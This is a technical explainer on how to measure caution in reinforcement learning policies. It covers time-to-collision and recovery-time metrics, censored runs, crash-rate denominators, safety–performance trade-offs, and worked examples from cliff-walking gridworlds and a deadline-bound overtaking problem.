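# Measuring caution in reinforcement learning policies: time to reach a safe distance and the cost of safety

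## What caution means in a learned policy and which quantities measure it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Researchers train such policies to drive cars and control robots, mostly in simulation because an untrained agent crashes often. A trained policy may crash rarely because it keeps well away from danger, because it reacts fast once danger is near, or because it has been lucky so far. Caution is the habit of keeping away from danger, and a crash count alone cannot measure it.

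### Policies and their two sources of randomness

The usual mathematical description of the problem is a Markov decision process, which *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) writes as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) is a number attached to that transition. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

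An episode is one run from start to finish. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys roughly 100 papers on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In those papers, an episode commonly ends when the car collides with something, reaches its goal, runs out of time, leaves its lane, or hardly moves for 30 to 60 seconds.

Randomness enters such a process in two ways. The same action in the same state can have different results, for example because a robot slips or a car's steering is imprecise. The policy can also be random, because many training methods produce a policy that assigns a probability to every action and then draws one. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff edge, and at each step its policy selects straight ahead with probability 0.97 and toward the edge with probability 0.03. The robot stays on the path for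 twenty steps with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The probability would be the same if the policy always selected straight ahead but a slippery surface gave the robot a 3% chance of sliding sideways at each step. Below, "stochastic actions" refers to both cases.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make a related distinction between domain risk, where the same action could have turned out better, and policy risk, where a different action could have. Their example of a hole in the ground shows why randomness matters for caution. If every move succeeds, an agent with enough experience can pass right beside the hole without ever falling in, so keeping a margin doesn't make it safer. If moves can slip, a wider margin means that more moves must go wrong before the agent falls.

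### Caution, safety and competence

Safety means how rarely crashes happen, caution means the margin kept before anything goes wrong, and competence means whether the driver can do the job. Suppose two commuters follow lorries along the same motorway every morning. One leaves a gap of ten metres and relies on quick reflexes and good brakes, while the other leaves sixty metres. If neither has an accident in a year, their safety records are identical, but the second driver is more cautious. A third commuter who is too nervous to set off also has a perfect safety record, but is not competent because they never get to work.

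A clean record is also weak evidence when it is short. A policy with a 2% chance of crashing in each episode will get through fifty independent episodes without a crash about 36% of the time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives definitions that sharpen the distinction between safety and caution. Let μ^π(s, a) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows policy π. This probability measures safety in the plain sense, and it depends on the policy's skill as well as its margin. A state is "p-irrecoverable" if even the best possible policy would reach an unsafe state from it with probability p or more. A car travelling at motorway speed five metres behind a braking lorry may be in such a state, however quick the driver's reflexes. In these terms, a cautious policy stays well clear of irrecoverable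 states, even when its skill would probably have been enough to stay safe with a smaller margin.

Trained policies can also crash rarely without being cautious. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in PufferDrive, a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes, and tested them on 10,000 held-out scenes. With no limit on how sharply the cars could brake or swerve, 98.74% of them reached their goal and 0.48% collided. But on far more than a quarter of their steps, these cars exceeded limits set at the extremes of observed human driving. The policies had learned to avoid collisions through last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues retrained with only actions within those limits, the best policy collided in 1.65% of cases, more than three times as often. A good part of the original low collision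 rate therefore depended on violent braking and swerving.

The limits also did not make the policy cautious. It spent about 74% of its driven steps in the range of acceleration and braking classed as aggressive, right up against the limit. Smooth motion is different from a wide margin, so an evaluator who wants to know the margin has to measure it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades competency by whether the car collides, and separately grades cautiousness by quantities such as the smallest time to collision.

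### Distances, times and endings

The quantities in common use do not all point the same way, and some of them do not measure caution at all.

| Quantity | What the evaluator records | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Smallest separation from the hazard during an episode | Larger: more cautious |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap divided by closing speed, usually the smallest value in the episode | Larger: more cautious |
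| Approach time | Time until the agent first comes within a stated distance of the hazard | Longer: more cautious |
| Recovery time | Time from losing a safe distance to restoring it | Shorter: more cautious |
| Crash rate | Crashes per episode, per kilometre or per step | Lower: safer, by caution, skill or luck |
| Completion rate | Share of episodes that reach the goal in time without a crash | Higher: more competent |
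| Freezing rate | Share of episodes that reach the time limit with neither a crash nor an arrival | Higher: excessively cautious, or simply unable |

Minimum distance is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to compare. Ten metres is ample in a car park but dangerously short on a motorway, so many rules increase the required distance with speed. The minimum also tends to be smaller in longer episodes, which allow more chances for a close approach.

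Time to collision (TTC) takes speed into account. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another at 14, closes the gap at 6 metres per second, so its TTC is 5 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 5 metres per second while the gap is still 30 metres, the closing speed rises to 15 and the TTC drops to 2 seconds. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026), a study of drivers who cut in, classes a TTC below 3 seconds as critical and below 2 as dangerous. Other studies use different thresholds.

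TTC is an incomplete measure of caution because a tailgating car can score perfectly until the car in front brakes. If both cars travel at exactly the same speed, the gap between them isn't closing, so their TTC is infinite even if they are five metres apart at 30 metres per second. The usual remedy is time headway, the time between the two cars passing the same point, which in this case is a sixth of a second. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) used it for cars that learn to change lanes together, checking each car's headway at every step of the evaluation episodes and keeping the smallest. Without a protective layer over the learned policy, the cars often fell below the limit of 0.5 seconds, and some crashed. With the layer, none fell below the limit. Headway works less well in towns because a stationary car never reaches the point that the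 car ahead has passed, and *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) prefers plain distance for stop-and-go traffic.

A long approach time is a sign of caution, but a long recovery time is a sign of too little, because the policy has remained in danger without doing much about it. Suppose the safe distance is 20 metres. One policy first comes within it after 12 seconds and is clear again at 14 seconds, so its approach time is 12 seconds and its recovery time is 2 seconds. Another first comes within it after 5 seconds and is also clear again at 14 seconds, so its approach time is 5 seconds and its recovery time is 9 seconds. The first policy is more cautious on both measures.

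Each measure can mislead. Slower agents score better on approach time, so an agent that never moves scores best. Recovery time depends on how recovery is defined, since a car staying close to the 20-metre line may cross it a dozen times. *PredActor* (2026), a study of humanoid robots withstanding pushes, therefore counts a recovery only if the robot stays within limits on height, tilt and rotation speed for 25 sustained steps after the push. Recovery also takes skill, so a cautious policy may fail to regain a safe distance because it brakes poorly.

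Predicted recovery time can also measure danger before anything has gone wrong. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent has one policy that pursues goals and another that only restores safety. One of the paper's strategies estimates how long the safety policy would need to return the agent to a safe set of states, and uses that estimate to decide which policy should act.

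The endings of episodes need the same care as the distances, because a policy can avoid collisions by barely moving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve driving policies in CARLA on ten routes that the policies had not met in training. One of them, VLM-RM, had the best crash rate in the comparison, with no collisions, but it completed no routes, averaged 0.08 kilometres per hour and covered 3.6 metres per episode. In *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) sort simulated runs into four outcomes: reaching the goal safely, stopping safely, driving inefficiently and driving unsafely. A car that merely stops therefore gets no credit for arriving.

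### Runs in which the event never happens

An approach or recovery time exists only if the agent approaches or recovers before the episode reaches its time limit or ends in a crash. Averaging over only the runs that have a time can reverse the result of a comparison.

Averaging recovery time over completed recoveries can make a policy look more cautious than it is, because the average leaves out failed runs. Suppose an evaluator puts two policies too close to a hazard five times each and allows 30 seconds for recovery. Policy A recovers after 4, 6 and 8 seconds in three runs, is still too close at the 30-second limit in the fourth, and crashes after 3 seconds in the fifth. Policy B recovers every time, after 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 seconds. A's average is 6 seconds and B's is 10, even though A failed in two of its five runs.

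Statisticians call a run censored when it ends before the event and they know only that the true time is longer than the observed time. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) points out that treating the cut-off as the event systematically underestimates the true time. The simplest fix is to count every failed run at the time limit and to say so. Policy A then averages (4 + 6 + 8 + 30 + 30) / 5 = 15.6 seconds and B averages 10, which reverses their order. The result is a restricted mean, the average time up to a stated cap, and it does not measure what would have happened after the cap.

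A restricted mean depends on its cap, however. If A's two failures had each been counted as 60 seconds, its average would have been 27.6 seconds, while B's would not have changed. *OSCAR* (2026) studies robots that must decide whether to wait for an obstacle to clear or take another route. It counts every failed run as the full timeout of 3,600 seconds, and it attributes one method's poor average to the size of that timeout. Evaluators should therefore compare restricted means only under the same cap.

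Reporting the whole distribution loses less information. For each time t, the evaluator plots F(t), the share of runs that have recovered by then. Policy A's curve rises early but levels off at 60%, while policy B's starts later and reaches 100% at 12 seconds. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) evaluates real robot arms with curves of this kind, using the time to complete a picking operation instead of recovery time. It treats a run that times out as censored, since the robot was still working at the time limit, and assigns an infinite time to a hard failure, such as an item dropped for good. The gap between the curve's final height and 100% is then the share of hard failures, and the restricted mean is the area above the curve up to the cap.

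Treating a crash like a timeout, as a censored run, inflates the estimated share of recoveries, especially for the policies that crash most. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for censored data, removes a censored run from the count when it ends and assumes that it would have continued much like the rest. If the evaluator enters policy A's crash as censored at 3 seconds, four runs remain, three of them recover, and the estimated share of recoveries by 8 seconds is 75%. If the evaluator enters the crash with an infinite time, the estimate is 60%, which matches the actual share.

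For approach times, the error is in the opposite direction. An agent that reaches the time limit without coming near the hazard has either been cautious or not moved, and dropping that run understates its caution. If the agent crashes into another object before coming near the hazard, counting the run at the time limit would record the crash as the longest possible approach time, so such crashes should be reported in a separate column.

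Even when all the runs are included, one number may not show which policy is better. In the five-run example, the median recovery time, with failures placed last, is 8 seconds for A and 10 for B, so A is better on the median but worse on the restricted mean. The two measures disagree because the curves cross and each measure weights a different part of them. Arkhangelskiy found a similar disagreement in real data. ACT, one of his four robot policies, ranked third on the restricted mean but first on the probability of beating a human operator's time in a random pairing. To decide whether two policies differ at all, he tests the largest vertical gap between their curves. This test detected a difference in two pairs of policies with 25 to 30 runs per policy and object. He estimates that an ordinary comparison of success rates would need 600 to 1,500 paired runs, but notes that the ratio depends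 on his choice of baseline test and the shape of his curves. The difference between the top two policies was within the noise on every test he tried.

### Per episode, per kilometre or per step

The choice of denominator for a crash rate can change how policies rank. Huang and colleagues report crashes during training in three ways for the same policies. Their episodes end when the car collides, gets stuck or leaves its lane, or after 3,000 metres.

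| Policy | Distance per episode | Share of episodes with a crash | Crashes per km | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 14 m | 0.083 | 130.77 | 3.028 |
| VLM-SR | 53 m | 0.024 | 42.73 | 0.192 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 m | 0.190 | 1.61 | 0.357 |
| Revolve-auto | 1,284 m | 0.930 | 0.81 | 0.281 |

Revolve-auto has the highest collision rate per episode of the twelve policies, but the lowest per kilometre. It drives well over a kilometre in a typical episode, so it has more opportunity to hit something. TIRL-SAC, whose only reward signal is a penalty for collisions, seldom crashes in an episode because it barely moves, and its collision rate per kilometre is the highest in the study. VLM-SR has the lowest collision rate per step, at an average speed of 1.49 kilometres per hour.

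Dividing TIRL-SAC's 0.083 by its 14 metres gives about 6 crashes per kilometre, far below the 131 in the table, so the published averages cannot all cover the same stretches of driving in the same way. Under this calculation, the order of TIRL-SAC and Revolve-auto still reverses, but Revolve-auto no longer ranks first per kilometre.

Rates per step can also mislead if an episode includes idle steps. Rothenhäusler and colleagues count violations of their limits only over the steps a car actually drives, leaving out those after it has reached its goal or left the simulation. Their episodes last 91 steps. A car that arrives after 40 steps and breaks a limit on 10 of them does so for 25% of its driving but only 11% of the episode, so counting the whole episode would make it look safer for finishing early. *PredActor*, by contrast, keeps robots that fall early in every denominator, so early failures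 are not excluded from its rates. No single denominator suits every case. A rate per kilometre suits a vehicle meant to cover ground but is undefined for one that stands still. A rate per step measures time at risk, and a rate per episode makes sense only when episodes are of similar length.

### The cost of safety and the trade-off curve

Margins are not free. A car that leaves a longer gap may arrive later, and *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, in which a penalty on low TTC teaches the car to keep its distance, has to balance that penalty against efficiency. The cost of safety is whatever speed, reward or completion a safer policy gives up relative to a less safe one. (It should not be confused with the safety cost, a number that some simulators charge for each unsafe step.)

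In tests by Huang and colleagues, a policy called Chen-SAC averaged 24.3 kilometres per hour, completed 50% of its routes and had 0.50 crashes per episode. Another policy, VLM-RL, averaged 14.4 kilometres per hour, completed 40% and had 0.10 crashes per episode. VLM-RL crashed less often, but it was about 10 kilometres per hour slower and its completion rate was 10 percentage points lower. Since a crash ends the episode, these figures also imply that half of VLM-RL's trials ended with neither an arrival nor a crash, so it may have crashed less partly because it got stuck.

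Whether a policy gives up too much performance for safety depends on what other policies achieve. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, records the best performance attainable at each level of safety. A policy lies below the curve if another policy dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good on both counts and better on one. DriveVLM-RL, with 57% completion and 0.20 crashes, does better than Chen-SAC on both, so Chen-SAC lies below the curve and its extra crashes bring no gain in completion. If performance is measured by average speed instead, Chen-SAC is on the curve because it is the fastest policy. VLM-RM, which neither moves nor crashes, is at the safe end of the curve under either measure. Neither DriveVLM-RL nor VLM-RL dominates the other, and the data could hardly rank them anyway, because the crash figure for DriveVLM-RL has a standard deviation of 0.26 across three training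 runs, larger than the figure itself.

Policies from different methods give only scattered points on the curve. Varying one parameter of a single method traces it more cleanly. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that must reach a goal, avoid hazards and keep their cumulative cost low. Its parameter p sets how strongly reaching the goal counts. When p is too low, the agent hardly moves, so its cost is minimal and it rarely reaches the goal. When p is between 0.1 and 0.7, the agent usually reaches the goal and incurs a moderate extra cost. In a simulated hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions, settings from 0.8 to 1.0 raise the cost sharply but barely increase how often the robot reaches the goal.

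## Grid worlds where moves can slip: distance from the edge against length of the path

Cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is the standard small example of a choice between a short path and a safe one. The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Each step moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right and earns a reward of −1. A step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode.

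The shortest path goes up one cell, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 steps. The safest path uses the top row, three cells from the cliff, and takes 17. If moves never slip, the returns (total rewards) are −13 and −17, and staying farther from the cliff has no benefit.

### Sarsa and Q-learning

In the textbook's version every move succeeds, and the randomness comes from the policy. While learning, the agent follows an ε-greedy rule, picking one of the four moves at random with probability ε and otherwise picking the move that currently has the highest estimated value. With ε at 0.1, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance (0.1/4) of accidentally stepping off on each move.

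Sarsa and Q-learning are two algorithms for learning those ratings. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each algorithm then moves Q(s, a) a little way toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in s′
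- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning's target is calculated as if every later move will be the best one, so it values a cell beside the cliff by the best move available there. Sarsa's target includes the accidental moves. At ε = 0.1, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points, an average loss of 2.5 points per step, or about 25 points over ten steps. The top row avoids nearly all of that loss but takes four extra steps. Sarsa therefore learns the longer path and Q-learning the shorter one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same split at ε = 0.3, with the Q-learning agent walking right above the cliff and the Sarsa agent keeping what the paper calls a "safe distance".

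With ε held at 0.1, the textbook's learning curves level off at a return of roughly −25 per episode for Sarsa and −50 for Q-learning. A rough calculation accounts for most of Q-learning's figure. Ten steps with a 2.5% risk each give a 22% chance of falling per attempt, or about 0.29 falls for each successful crossing. Those falls lower the return by 29 points, the path's 13 steps lower it by another 13, and random moves and repeated stretches account for much of the rest.

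Sarsa keeps its distance from the edge because of its own exploration, so the margin disappears when exploration stops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning if the exploration rate ε falls to zero while the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely. Reducing exploration also narrows the differences among variants of Q-learning. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared several variants on the cliff, with ε either fixed at 0.1 or shrinking as the agent revisited a cell. With the shrinking ε, all of them earned higher returns, and their final returns were almost equal.

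Changing ε during the test can therefore reverse the ranking of Q-learning and Sarsa. Researchers frequently train a Q-learning agent with random exploration and then test it without exploration (ε = 0), as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* points out. In that test, Q-learning's path never leads to a fall and returns −13, which is better than Sarsa's −17. A comparison on the cliff means little unless it states the value of ε used in the test.

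If moves can slip, an agent near the edge can still fall after exploration is turned off. In that case Q-learning also learns to keep away from the edge, because slips affect which state s′ the agent arrives in, and both algorithms' update targets depend on s′. The two algorithms differ only in how they treat randomness that comes from the policy.

Some researchers prefer Sarsa for the margin it leaves. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024), which trains robots from recorded data, cites the cliff as a reason to accept a slightly lower return for staying far enough from the edge that one mistake cannot cause a fall. Others want the margin only during training. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) proposed G-learning for this. Its early estimates allow for random actions, and its later ones approach those of the best policy. At ε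 = 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff during training even better than Expected Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions.

### First-step equations

A return mixes time and falls in a single number. First-step equations separate them, for any fixed policy in a world small enough to list its states. Let P(s′|s) be the probability that the agent's next state is s′ when it is now in s, counting both slips and random choices by the policy. Let h(s) be the expected number of steps from s to the goal. The agent spends one step, lands in some s′, and has h(s′) steps left on average, so

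h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s) h(s′), with h = 0 at the goal.

If an agent is one cell from its goal and each move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, then h = 1 + 0.1h, which gives h = 1/0.9, or 1.11 steps. The probability u(s) of falling before reaching the goal follows the same logic without the 1, because it counts no time:

u(s) = Σ P(s′|s) u(s′), with u = 1 in the cliff and u = 0 at the goal.

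Suppose an agent walks along an edge ten cells long, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it one cell toward the edge instead of in the intended direction. After a slip, the policy directs the agent back to its original row before continuing, and the move back can slip too.

If the path runs one cell from the edge, any slip makes the agent fall. The agent must make ten moves, each with a 10% chance of slipping, so it falls with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%.

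If the path runs two cells from the edge, let u be the probability of falling before the agent gains the next column, and let v be the same probability after one slip. A fall now takes two slips without a complete recovery between them:

u = 0.1v and v = 0.1 + 0.9u

Substituting gives u = 0.01 + 0.09u, so u = 0.01/0.91 = 1/91, or about 1.1% per column. Over ten columns the probability of a fall is 1 − (90/91)¹⁰, or 10.5%.

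At a distance of three cells there are three equations instead of two, and they give a chance of 1/820 per column and 1.2% over the ten columns. The three results match the gambler's ruin formula, which gives the chance that a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.9 goes broke before getting one coin ahead. For starting amounts of one, two and three coins, the chances are 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10, 1/(1 + 9 + 81) = 1/91 and 1/(1 + 9 + 81 + 729) = 1/820.

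The time equation works in the same way. On the textbook's grid, with slips only along the edge, the three paths compare as follows.

| Distance from the edge | Steps if nothing slips | Chance of falling in one crossing | Average moves along the edge before passing it or falling | Average arrival time if a fall means starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 13 | 65.1% | 6.5 | 25.4 |
| 2 cells | 15 | 10.5% | 11.5 | 18.2 |
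| 3 cells | 17 | 1.2% | 12.4 | 19.6 |

Each extra cell of distance from the edge adds two steps, one on the way out and one on the way back. The path beside the edge has the shortest average episode (fourth column) only because about two-thirds of its crossings end early in the cliff, so an evaluator should not treat a short episode as a fast crossing.

If a fall ends the episode, some runs never arrive and the expected arrival time is infinite. The last column therefore uses the textbook's rule, under which every run eventually arrives. At two cells, for example, each attempt takes an average of 3 steps to reach the edge and 11.5 along it, and 89.5% of attempts succeed. The expected time is therefore 14.5/0.895, or 16.2 steps, plus 2 steps down to the goal, for a total of 18.2.

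On arrival time alone, two cells is the best distance. The path beside the edge is slower because the agent keeps falling and starting again, and at three cells the detour adds more time than avoiding falls saves. With the textbook's penalty of 100 points for a fall, the average returns are about −210 beside the edge, −30 at two cells and −21 at three, so three cells is best. Moving from two cells to three adds two steps, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a fall is more than about 13 points, on top of the time the fall wastes. Even in a model this simple, a wider margin is not always better.

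The model leaves out slips on the way out and back. In the textbook's layout these would only add time, because the cells at the foot of those two columns are the start and the goal. In a different layout they could also cause falls. The model also ignores slips sideways or away from the edge, and it assumes that each slip is independent of the last. This last assumption matters most, because it is why each extra cell cuts the risk by a factor of about nine. If one slip made the next more likely, as on a patch of ice, an extra cell would reduce the risk by less.

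### An agent that is told its distance to the hazard

In cliff walking, the agent discovers the hazard by falling into it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent would do better if it knew from the start how far away the hazard was. One of their small test worlds, built at DeepMind, is island navigation, in which a robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water. Water breaks the robot and ends the episode. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. At every step the agent also receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves needed to get there. The agent is supposed to keep this distance above zero at all times, including while it is learning.

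Leike and colleagues trained two then recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use a side constraint, so the distance signal made no difference.

That count measures safety during training, which matters for a robot that trains outside a simulator, but not how cautious the finished policy is. The constraint requires only a distance above zero, which every dry cell satisfies, so a robot that walks along the shore scores the same as one that walks inland. Moves on the island never slip, so keeping a margin would not make a trained policy any safer once its exploration is off. An evaluator could still measure the margin from the same signal by recording the smallest distance in each episode.

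Another world in the suite isolates the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning without an edge. The agent can walk straight to a gold coin worth 50 points, or first drink a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes far longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky. Its Q-learning update values the drunken state by the best route from there to the gold, although the agent is very unlikely to follow that route. When Leike and colleagues replaced that update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask.

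### Slips with a guard against them

In newer grid experiments, the environment itself makes moves slip. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, used a 5-by-5 grid with the start and the goal in the middle of opposite sides. Three hazard cells form a barrier between them, and the shortest path around it takes eight steps. At each step the agent chooses a direction and one of two modes.

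| Result of a move | Normal mode | Shield mode |
|---|---|---|
| Intended direction | 70% | 60% |
| Sideways (each side) | 10% | 12% |
| Backwards | 5% | 6% |
| Stays in place | 5% | 10% |
| If the move would enter a hazard | The agent enters it | The agent stays where it is |

A regular controller chooses the direction to keep the average cost per step low, where every step short of the goal costs 1. An emergency controller chooses the mode. Over a long run, the probability that the agent has not yet entered a hazard shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where n is the number of steps. The emergency controller tries to make Λ as large as possible, even if the regular controller picks the worst direction. For an agent walking one cell from an endless edge with a 10% chance of slipping at each step, Λ would be 0.9. In Shield mode, Λ is 1 because the agent never enters a hazard.

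Lin and colleagues trained this method and two earlier ones, RCRL and RESPO, with 100 random seeds each. They then tested the policies for up to 60 decisions, with exploration off and slips on. Their method had a violation probability of exactly zero and a higher probability of reaching the goal than either of the others, both of which often entered the hazards. All three could choose Shield mode, so the earlier methods could have avoided every violation but did not learn to.

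Slips make the trip much longer than eight decisions. With Shield mode on throughout and the best direction chosen in every cell, first-step equations applied to the published probabilities give an average of about 14.6 decisions. This policy would almost always arrive within the 60-decision limit, so if a learned policy often runs out of time, the cause is its choices rather than the slips.

The zero is a weaker sign of caution than it looks. Shield mode blocks every move into a hazard, so an agent using it can stand right beside the barrier at no risk, and the experiment doesn't record how far away the agent stays. The agent learned when to switch on shield mode, which slows its moves. Lin and colleagues state that the accompanying safety proof covers only the policy that unlimited training would produce, run without exploration. It doesn't cover the training itself or a policy taken after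 a fixed number of steps.

### When the better path depends on the weather

The worked example used a 10% slip rate, and the best distance changes with that rate. If only one move in a thousand slips, an agent one cell from the edge falls in about 1% of crossings. With a penalty of 50 points per fall, that risk lowers the expected return by about half a point. The agent would lose more by taking the two extra steps needed to walk one cell further out, so the shorter path is better.

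Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, built a cliff of this kind. They kept the textbook's grid, set the penalty for a fall at 50 points, and added four kinds of weather: clear, or ice on the western, middle or eastern part of the path. Ice raises the chance of slipping in six cells near the cliff. The path along the edge is comparatively safe in clear weather, but a detour through the upper rows is often better when there is ice. The agent doesn't observe the ice, so it predicts the slip probabilities from noisy weather readings and plans a path using that prediction.

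Zhao and colleagues made the prediction deliberately hard. Clear weather outnumbered each kind of ice 15 to 1 in the training data, and every test had ice in the middle. The readings for clear weather and middle ice also had the same average, so the agent could barely distinguish them. A predictor trained only for accuracy can do well on such data by predicting clear weather, and then send the agent along an icy edge.

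The alternative, decision-focused learning, trains the predictor on the quality of the path that results from its predictions. Each method's score is its regret, the value lost compared with an agent that knows the true slip probabilities. The best decision-focused versions had lower average regret on the ice than the accuracy-trained baseline, though one version improved on it only slightly. In an earlier configuration, which used a different regret scale, the baseline's regret was 14.75 and the best version's was 7.21, and that version had the lower regret on all ten random seeds.

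Lower regret on ice is consistent with more cautious paths but doesn't establish them, because regret combines falls and detours, and Zhao and colleagues report neither separately. The test also contains no clear days, so a policy that always took the long way round could score well even though it would waste steps in clear weather.

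## Overtaking and near-accident driving: finishing safely before a deadline

In the cliff task, the agent lost a little reward for every extra step. Under a deadline, it fails if it finishes even one step late and gains nothing extra by finishing early. A cautious policy's score can therefore depend heavily on the time limit.

### The Queue of Cars

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) devised a small overtaking problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. A car is stuck behind a queue that moves intermittently, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can wait in the queue, which is safe and moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. It can also try to overtake, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision with oncoming traffic. A collision ends the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing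 otherwise.

Neither this version of the paper nor the one Pardo and colleagues published in 2018 specifies what happens in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. The calculations below assume the car stays where it is.

First-step equations, as in the cliff example, solve the two simplest policies. If the car always waits, the expected time h per slot satisfies h = 1 + 0.5h, so h is 2 steps. The trip takes 18 steps on average and never ends in a crash. If the car always overtakes, its chance s of getting past one slot satisfies s = 0.8 + 0.1s, so s is 8/9. Its chance of getting past all nine is (8/9)⁹, or 34.6%. Each slot takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 steps on average, so the cars that reach the exit take an average of 10 steps.

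A policy can also overtake at some slots and wait at others. Each slot where it overtakes shortens the trip by 0.89 steps on average and multiplies the chance of survival by 8/9. With three such slots, the trip takes 15.3 steps and the car survives 70.2% of the time. The first overtaking slot lowers survival by 11.1 percentage points, but the ninth lowers it by only 4.3, because a car that overtakes at eight other slots will probably crash anyway.

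### Two policies under five deadlines

The always-wait policy gets every car to the exit when there is no deadline, but to finish within 12 steps, a car must move forward on at least nine of them. Only 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences contain that many advances.

| Time limit | Always wait: reaches the exit | Always overtake: reaches the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| 15 steps | 30.4% | 34.6% |
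| 16 steps | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| 18 steps | 59.3% | 34.6% |
| 24 steps | 92.4% | 34.6% |

The ranking reverses when the time limit rises from 15 to 16 steps, although neither policy has changed. Extra time helps only cars that are still on the road. Nearly all the cars that always overtake have arrived or crashed by step 12, so a longer limit adds almost nothing to their completion rate. The waiting cars are all still intact when the limit expires, and most need only a few more steps to arrive.

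A completion rate also gives a crash and a late arrival the same score, though few evaluators would consider them equally bad. Even a small extra penalty for crashing can change the ranking. With a 15-step limit, waiting becomes the better policy if that penalty exceeds about 7% of the value of an arrival. With a 12-step limit, the penalty would have to exceed about 41%. A comparison under a deadline therefore depends on the time limit and crash penalty the evaluator chooses.

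### A policy that can see the clock

Neither of these policies accounts for the time left. A car five slots from the exit should wait if it has ten steps left and overtake if it has six, but an agent that observes only its position can't distinguish the two situations. Pardo and colleagues call this state aliasing. They argue that when a task has a real deadline, the remaining time is part of the state of the world, so the agent should observe it.

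Working backwards from the deadline gives the best action for every combination of position and remaining time. With nine slots to go, the car should start overtaking when 12 or fewer steps remain. With five slots to go, the threshold is 7 steps, and with one slot to go, the car should overtake only on the last step. The exact results below use a limit of 15 steps, as in Pardo and colleagues' experiments.

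| Policy | Reaches the exit | Crashes | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 30.4% | 0% | 69.6% |
| Always overtake | 34.6% | 65.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Toss a coin at every step | 44.6% | 47.9% | 7.6% |
| Best use of the clock | 60.2% | 34.3% | 5.5% |

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent that observed the remaining time learned to adapt its overtaking to that time and to its distance from the exit. Five agents that did not observe the remaining time learned five different patterns, depending on the random seed, and none of them adapted.

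A policy can use its time well and still crash often. The best policy crashes in about a third of its runs with a limit of 15 steps. The same rule crashes in 55% of runs with a limit of 12 steps and in about 3% with 24. An evaluator who tested it under only one limit could call it reckless or careful, depending on the limit. These crash rates also assume that the car stops overtaking once it can no longer arrive in time. The reward doesn't encourage this, because a car that can't reach the exit in time earns zero whether it waits or crashes.

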